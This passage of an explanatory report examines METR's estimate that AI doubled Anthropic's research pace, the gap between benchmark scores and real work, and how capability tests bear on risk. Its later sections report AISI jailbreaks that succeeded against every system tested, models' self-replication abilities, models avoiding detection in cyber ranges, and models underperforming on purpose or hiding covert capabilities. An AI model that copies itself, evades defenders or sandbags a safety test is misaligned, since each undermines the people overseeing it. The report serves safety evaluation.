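METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers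 told METR of "signs of life".

Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's best evidence because it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. Before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

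The AECI result is public and can be disputed, but the redactions leave readers relying largely on METR's judgement for the 80% guess. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, though, because METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### A single jump or a faster pace?

The scores of Anthropic's released models do not clearly show that its progress sped up. Anthropic put Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, about 5.8 AECI points above the trend line through its earlier frontier models. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above that line. These scores are what one would expect if Anthropic had built a bigger model without speeding up its research.

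A one-time jump in AI capability and a lasting increase in the pace of progress can look alike for months. The table shows two cases for an invented index that had been rising by 15 points a year. In the first, the index keeps that pace but also jumps by 6 points after six months. In the second, the pace doubles to 30 points a year from the start.

| Months since the start | Old pace with one jump | Doubled pace |
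|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13.5 points gained | 15 points gained |
| 9 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 21 | 30 |

The two cases differ by less than the normal scatter between models at six months, but by 9 points at twelve months. The newest models are therefore the most useful for telling the explanations apart, and some of Anthropic's newest models were unreleased.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but argues that including internal models rules out that reading. With the newest models included, the estimated acceleration rose to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 times in an earlier system card.

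But the change could be partly a jump and partly a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. If so, part of the 1.9 comes from a one-off gain that will not repeat unless Anthropic moves to a larger class of model again.

The internal models may also add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace of 29 points a year.

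Analysts can also overstate the pace of progress if they date old models by release and new ones by completion, because developers finish models before releasing them. If a gain of 29 points really took 14 months, dating the last model two months too early would raise the apparent pace from about 25 points a year to 29.

### Other reasons for the bend

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. This removes the most obvious alternative to AI-assisted research as an explanation for faster progress, though outsiders cannot verify METR's finding.

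Reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist pointed out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up then. Their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, and the change is visible even in the ordinary ECI. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have benefited later from the training methods that had already helped OpenAI.

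During METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI had already sped up and Anthropic had not. This would explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since Anthropic's new pace looks more exceptional compared with its own slow past than with the whole industry.

A trend for the whole industry can also change because a different company has taken the lead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, came to make up more of the total.

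METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the acceleration a year later, so the bend could have begun with better reinforcement learning and continued because of AI assistance. The main evidence for the role of AI assistance is redacted. Some public evidence comes from OpenAI, whose pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, which better reinforcement learning would not directly explain. But this is weak evidence about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

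Results from further models should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic has only caught up with a better training method, its progress should continue along the new trend line or flatten as the gains run out. If AI assistance is the main cause and gets stronger with each model, the line should eventually bend upwards again.

The start date also affects how large the acceleration appears. A baseline period split evenly between Epoch's two rates, 6 and 14 points a year, would average 10 points a year. A later rate of 20 would be double that average but only about 1.4 times the more recent rate of 14. METR lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason its estimate could be too high.

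The choice of benchmarks is also a problem, and adding more models will not fix it. The AECI covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, which are also the easiest to train for with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models may have improved more at these tasks than at research judgement or loosely defined work. METR also warns of overfitting to benchmarks and reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The finding of doubled progress is therefore best read as a claim about well-specified tasks, which is how METR worded it.

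### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts by splitting progress into two parts, more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose better algorithms provide a share $s$ of normal progress. If the overall pace doubles while compute grows at its usual rate, algorithmic progress has to supply the whole increase, so it must speed up by a factor of

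$$f = \frac{1 + s}{s} = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is two-thirds, $f$ is 2.5, and if $s$ is one half, $f$ is 3. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra widens that range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The next step concerns how researchers find better algorithms. They need labour $L$, to think of ideas and write the code, and computing power $K$ for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

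$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto L^{0.5} K^{0.5}$$

If $K$ stays on its old path, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives Cotra's range of four to nine.

The required boost from AI is larger if faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, making each new improvement harder to find. Human staff numbers are growing at about the old rate, so AI would have to provide a steadily larger boost to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the boost may need to be about tenfold. If new ideas are not getting harder to find that quickly, the range stays at fourfold to ninefold.

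The table shows how much changing one assumption affects the answer. Algorithmic progress is two to three times as fast in every row except those that change the overall pace or the share of algorithms.

| Assumption | Required speed-up of labour |
|---|---|
| Cotra's starting case | 4 to 9 times |
| Overall pace is 1.4 times the old one, not 2 (with $s$ from one half to two-thirds) | 2.6 to 3.2 |
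| Algorithms provide 0.5 of the usual 0.55 units of yearly progress | 4.4 |
| Algorithms provide 0.1 of the 0.55 units | 42 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45 | 3.5 to 7.4 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.3 and compute 0.7 | 10 to 39 |
| Compute for experiments has also doubled relative to its old path | 2 to 4.5 |

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms add between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, with a central estimate of 0.3. The central estimate gives an eightfold speed-up of labour, which is within Cotra's range, but it is based on only three families of Meta models. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress would favour lower estimates of the speed-up.

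The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for limited compute. If researchers soon have to wait for experiments to finish, even unlimited labour might not double progress.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) questions the assumption that compute for experiments stayed on its previous trend. METR ruled out growth in the compute used to train models, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers produce ideas faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. After accounting for this, Tadepalli estimates AI's share of the acceleration at below 50%.

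Tadepalli uses the table's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If both inputs triple, algorithmic progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the rise on a logarithmic scale. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But if the company bought the extra compute only because AI made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the whole gain. The distinction matters mainly for policy, since on Tadepalli's account a limit on research compute would slow progress more than one would expect from METR's 80%.

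Cotra compares a tenfold boost to researchers living through ten days for each day outside. This is a much stronger claim than a tenfold increase in code output. It also implies a larger gain than hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to interpret the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported with Mythos Preview. A true fourfold gain would mean that AI was as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

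By October, some of Anthropic's staff were putting the gain at 12-fold in informal polls. Cotra notes that this agrees well with the calculation, but METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had not thought long about their answers. In the reverse calculation, using Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a fourfold gain in labour would double algorithmic progress and raise the overall pace by only about 55%. Someone who finds a tenfold gain hard to believe therefore has reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace, though not to doubt the AECI scores.

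Cotra goes further and argues that acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up work on their successors. Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent more acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. Progress will compound only if AI's contribution grows faster than ideas become harder to find, and one year of data cannot show whether it does.

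### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a capability threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the company reaches it under two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

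Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two in its public risk report in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

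METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. In November, Cotra took the firmer personal view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

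METR's AECI estimate is too uncertain to show whether the ratio of the recent pace to the earlier one is above or below two. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. The answer also depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with an average over 19 months, and a faster stretch within those months would raise the baseline and lower the ratio.

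Anthropic's policy counts expected progress as well as measured progress, so the company did not have to wait for a clear measurement. In early November it wrote in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. METR had seen forecasts for a future model during its eleven weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check whether such expectations are reasonable.

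## Do test results carry over to real work?

METR limited its estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic to well-specified tasks, and most capability indicators have the same limit. Benchmark tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually score them, but real workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out.

Models get the most practice at the kind of work that tests measure. Reinforcement learning works best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A test score can therefore overstate a model's general usefulness even without contamination or cheating.

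The choice of tasks may also exaggerate the rate of progress. In its January 2026 notes, METR explains that most benchmark developers write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. This leaves out work that nobody expects models to do soon, where progress is probably slower. In the same notes, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

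### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

In the spreadsheet benchmark, a model could get every total right but write formulas so tangled that the accountant couldn't update the file the following month. The scoring program would still count the file as repaired.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of this problem on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' automated tests 38% of the time (95% interval: 19% to 57%). METR's staff then read 15 of its code changes and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial extra work.

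Four of those 15 changes had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each change, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. With the slope of 0.6 used in earlier examples, that implies a 44% success rate on 1.3-hour tasks, close to the 38% METR found. The time horizon therefore predicted fairly well whether the agent's code would work on a real project, but not whether the project could use it without changes.

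The sample was small. Even if 18% of the agent's changes were acceptable, METR would find no acceptable ones in a sample of 15 about one time in 20. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software projects, and METR used a basic scaffold.

A larger study by METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 code changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, without knowing which changes came from AI models. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model with 34% approval therefore scores 50%.

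After this adjustment, approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, and others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit on the models, because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

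Automatic tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. METR looked for this error in changes that had failed the automatic tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the maintainers would have accepted a rejected change.

Approval rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

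The share of passing code that was good enough to use held steady or rose slightly, even though maintainer approval rose by fewer points a year than automatic scores. METR's adjusted and unadjusted results imply that automatic scores averaged about 58% and rose 28 points a year, while adjusted approval averaged about 33% and rose 18 points. If maintainers had always approved the same share of passing changes, approval would have risen by only about 16 points a year.

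### Tasks that need judgement

Code review still starts from a clear request to fix a particular bug. For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work where much of the difficulty is deciding what is worth doing.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The test on philosophical arguments, where models did worse than people, resembles one of the five tasks METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

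Models may still be improving at judgement despite these results. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could clear the bar without being useful. The ratings are too coarse to give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

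Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this weakness matters for forecasts that AI will soon automate the field. An agent that could write any evaluation on request would speed up METR's work, but staff would still have to decide which evaluations to build.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam tried to directly measure the gap between tests and real work. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and compared them with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

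Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes respectively. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. The disagreement is over the gap's size and cause.

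Naam responds to three objections, the first being that the ECI may not be the best measure. At 4.5 to 5 ECI points per doubling, the index would have to be off by about 23 to 25 points to explain a 33-fold gap. An error that large is unlikely, since it exceeds the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's results also suggest that the converted horizons are roughly right. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about a working week, and 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, which would put Astra's at 7 to 10 hours. If Naam's 33-fold ratio uses the same 12-minute internal figure, the benchmark-based horizon is 6.6 hours, just below that range.

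The 80% horizon is less certain. If Moss was right that METR overstates it roughly tenfold, the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold. If Barry's statistical model is right, METR's estimate is too low and the gap is about 66-fold.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best models available, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which are matched to the companies' own models. Anthropic's agents may still do better on real work, but Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, and Naam urges it to do so.

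### The effect of impossible tasks

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some of the work that staff give to agents may be impossible for anyone, perhaps because the request leaves out something essential or the research idea doesn't work. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible, the success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

$$p = (1-q)\,\sigma(a - b\log_2 t)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Even a perfect agent would then succeed only $1-q$ of the time. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% on the full set, however short the tasks were.

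OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow an estimate of how much this matters. The table shows the horizons on the tasks that are possible. They come from fitting the formula to the March and October rates, as if every task in a group had the length at the group's logarithmic midpoint.

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
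|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 1.1 hours | 3.5 hours | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 1.5 hours | 5.7 hours | 25 minutes | 78 minutes |

If every task was possible, the 80% horizon barely grew, as Naam argues, although the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months and the 80% horizon every 4.3 months, about as fast as in METR's recent trends. So the same success rates are consistent with either a growing gap or a constant one.

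A 30% share of impossible tasks is plausible, since OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro, a prepared benchmark, was broken. But impossible tasks cannot explain the whole difference in level. Even if 30% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon in October would be about a fifth of Naam's 6.6 hours. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the data.

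Differences in how long people take could explain much of the rest of the gap. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, a task estimated at 12 minutes might take one of METR's contractors 1 to 3.6 hours. That alone would reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. If 30% of the tasks were also impossible, even the fivefold correction would almost close the gap.

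Neither correction is established, but both are large enough to make 33 a poor estimate of how much benchmarks overstate what models can do.

### What staff choose to delegate

OpenAI's success rates cover only the tasks that staff gave to agents. If staff keep the hardest work for themselves, the rates overstate how useful agents are across all research. But staff may also give agents tasks that are unlikely to succeed, since a failed attempt takes little of their own time. Udinmwen reports that AI use by some researchers costs up to $23,000 a day, so price does not seem to limit them much.

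The way staff choose tasks to delegate can also hide improvement. Suppose they always give agents tasks that they expect the agents to complete successfully about half the time. As the agents improve, staff will give them harder tasks, and the success rate will stay near 50%, perhaps even among tasks of the same length.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The agents' success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running finished models. If the two kinds of task are about equally long, that difference is equivalent to a roughly 39-fold change in task length on the October curve with no impossible tasks. The gap between two kinds of work inside one company may therefore be as large as Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work.

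### Freelance projects and developers' speed

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests whether AI is useful by giving agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the finished work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

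The best agent's odds of success on freelance projects rose about 27-fold in 13 months. This is the strongest evidence that recent progress extends beyond tasks that a program can score. Performance on these projects can still lag far behind results on other tests. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a time horizon of about a working week but fails on nearly four out of five of the projects.

Freelance projects are still easier to hand over than most office work. The client has to describe the job to a stranger and accept a finished product, so the index is weak evidence about work that depends on knowing colleagues or a company's history. The latest scores also come from a developer with a commercial interest in the results.

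METR's studies of software developers measure something closer to everyday use. In a randomised trial, METR compared how long experienced open-source developers took on tasks with and without AI. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that the models of early 2025 slowed developers down by 19%, although the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The time needed to repair the agents' code may partly explain the slowdown.

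By February 2026, METR's newer data suggested that recent models were making developers meaningfully faster, but METR now considers the method behind those data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work.

The people and tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to be missing from a study. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not affect the rest, saving 20% overall. If the developer leaves three of those four tasks out of the study, the measured saving falls to about 7%.

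Time per task can also mislead when developers run several agents at once. If three tasks each take 90 minutes with AI instead of an hour, the time per task has risen by half. But a developer who does all three at once finishes in 90 minutes instead of three hours, so output has doubled. METR is therefore looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of records of developers' work with agents.

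Even a real gain in coding may produce a much smaller gain in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks could explain why releases grew less than the amount of code. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in output would mean that coding had taken up about 36% of the work before. Developers may also have written code that added little, so the figures don't show that coding became 2.8 times as fast. The download figures are another reason for caution, because even a release may be of little use to anyone.

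### A lower level or slower growth?

There is strong evidence that models do worse on real work than on tests. It comes from maintainers' reviews, freelance projects and OpenAI's own records, which have different weaknesses. There is much less evidence that progress on real work is slower. The Remote Labor Index rose quickly, the share of test-passing code that maintainers would accept did not fall, and OpenAI's internal success rates don't show whether progress is slower. Progress is most likely to be slower on work that depends on judgement, but nobody has measured the rate of improvement there well.

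Forecasts depend on whether the gap stays constant or grows. If it stayed at 33-fold, AI systems would reach each time horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on benchmarks, at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons on real work doubled only every five months while benchmark horizons kept their current pace, the gap would almost double in a year, to about 63-fold, and the delay would keep growing.

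Repeating METR's maintainer study with newer models would help settle the question, since the latest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Laboratories could do more by drawing a random sample from all their research tasks, including those that staff kept for themselves, and giving it to each new model. People would have to attempt the tasks that the agents failed, to find out which were impossible, and laboratories would need to time these people the way METR timed its contractors. If the gap between results on this sample and on benchmarks stayed the same across models, benchmarks would be overstating only the level of capability. If the gap widened, they would also be overstating the rate of progress.

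## What do capability results say about risk?

The gap between tests and real work affects estimates of danger as well as usefulness. A model that can break into a simulated network may fail against a real one. Even a model that could succeed does harm only if someone uses it to attack or it attacks unprompted, and if neither its safeguards nor the target's defences stop the attack.

| Link in the chain | Question | Where the evidence comes from |
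|---|---|---|
| Ability | Could the model do the harmful thing, or help a person do it? | Capability tests and uplift studies |
| Inclination | Would a person want to use it that way, or would the model do it unprompted? | Behaviour tests and incidents |
| Safeguards | Would refusals, filters or monitoring stop it? | Testers' attempts to get past them |
| Access | Who can run the model, and with which tools? | Release terms and the progress of open-weight models |
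| Defences | Could the people or systems exposed to it withstand it? | Tests on defended targets, and real attacks |

Capability tests mainly help show whether an AI system is able to cause harm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes a similar distinction in assessing the danger that AI agents deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. It sorts the evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into means, motive and opportunity.

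An invented example shows how little ability may matter on its own. Suppose 1,000 people a year would like to use a certain model for a cyberattack. Of these, 30% can get access to it, and 10% of those get past its safeguards. The model completes 60% of attacks on poorly defended networks and none on the rest, and 5% of networks are poorly defended. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

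$$1000 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.9$$

If the model improved until it completed every attack on a poorly defended network, the number would rise to 1.5. If the developer instead released the weights, so that all 1,000 people had access and could remove the safeguards, the number would rise to 30, even though a capability test would show no change.

Real links also affect one another, which the multiplication ignores. A more capable model may beat better defences and tempt more people to try.

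### What AISI's trends report covers

AISI's trends report of December 2025 covers more of this chain than most capability tracking does. Across more than 30 models, AISI found that ability had risen in every field it tested:

| Test | Earlier models | Best models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
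| Self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | worse than PhD holders (2022) | up to 60% better than PhD holders |

PhD holders scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did "60% better" scored about 61%. Answering such questions well doesn't guarantee good laboratory work. Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish.

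The self-replication tasks test skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power, but much worse at copying themselves onto the new machines and staying there. A real attempt would have to get through every stage without anyone noticing. A model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 20% and 10% on four stages averages over 50%, but its chance of completing all four is under 2%.

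AISI also tested safeguards by trying to jailbreak models, or get them to answer requests they are supposed to refuse. For every system it tested, it found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, but the effort required varied widely. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes with one leading system and over seven hours with another released six months later.

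That is a 40-fold improvement in half a year, much faster than the growth in any of AISI's capability measures. But it comes from only two systems, in one of the fields that companies defend most heavily. Across a larger set of models, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Capability is therefore a very poor guide to the strength of safeguards, which depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

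### How fast are cyber abilities growing?

AISI applies METR's time-horizon method to its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports horizons at 80% success, including 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

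In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Some of the difference may come from the choice of period, as with METR's trend. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the chart in the trends report goes back to early 2023. Leaving out any single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

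Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then scored far above both trends. At the faster rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 45 minutes in seven months. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six tasks of more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, and its task suite, in which the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, was no longer hard enough to find out. Six tasks are also too few to show how reliable a model is. A model that can do 80% of such tasks has a 26% chance of passing all six, even if it always gets the same result when it repeats a task.

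AISI normally limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit makes models comparable over time, but the results understate what they can do. This is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it makes the results a poor basis for ruling out a danger, because an attacker can use more tokens. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising such limits changes both how capable each model looks and how fast frontier capabilities appear to improve.

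### What undefended targets leave out

AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, are more realistic than the narrow suite. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step corporate attack in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, so the results leave out the work of breaking in. They also leave out the chance that a defender notices. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, 19% of attacks would avoid detection throughout, and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. With a 10% chance at each step, it would fall to 2%.

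These figures are based on the assumption that an attacker is equally likely to be detected at every step, but a capable model might learn to avoid detection. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, which should replace such guesses with measurements.

### Why tests can rule a danger out but not in

Laboratories use capability tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety policies. They usually choose tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity. If a model can't do these tasks, it almost certainly can't do the dangerous activity. Passing doesn't show that it can, because the activity may also require skills that the test leaves out.

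Suppose a developer initially sees a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 98% of the time. How often a harmless model passes depends on how hard the test is:

| Result | Harmless models that pass | Chance that this model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a hard test | 10% | 0.6% |
| Passes a hard test | 10% | 71% |
| Passes a saturated test | 95% | 21% |

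A developer learns almost nothing when a model passes a saturated test, since nearly every model passes. Failing a hard test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but only if the test brings out the model's full ability. Errors that make scores too low are therefore the worst kind when judging safety. If a weak scaffold, a small budget or deliberate underperformance made dangerous models fail 30% of the time instead of 2%, the chance that a model that failed is dangerous would be about 8% instead of 0.6%.

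When models pass all the tests, the developer has to rely on expert judgement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document of the same name, notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether models can automate AI research have saturated. Anthropic kept its risk rating at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. Its threshold for AI-accelerated research now depends on the pace of progress, which also takes considerable judgement to assess.

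OpenAI was also judging from incomplete evidence when it restricted work on Astra in August. A company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may not get it until the model does damage.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how small a part capability tests can play in a risk assessment. One section deals with misalignment, which is behaviour that a model's developer did not want or authorise. Anthropic's argument there includes these claims:

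- Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed.
- The harm to expect from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment that remain.

Only the first claim is about ability. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models get larger.

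AI/TLDR's *Daily Digest* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain after incidents during its cyber evaluations, not because a model had failed a test. The same report covers Model 2, an internal model that is more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Keeping it private protects the public from misuse, but Anthropic's staff and systems are still exposed to it.

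The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic found that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had left a gap for eleven months. The models were no more capable than before, so someone following only their test scores would have seen no reason to change either rating.

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research twice. In February, Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence Anthropic presented did not adequately support this. METR had access to a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data, and agreed that the risk was low, although the models might already have crossed the threshold.

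These two findings are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which should be crossed before serious harm occurs. The danger is that a company might move the threshold because no disaster has followed, or describe a result just below it as well below it. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that calling the acceleration "roughly twofold" would have told readers more than calling it "less than twofold".

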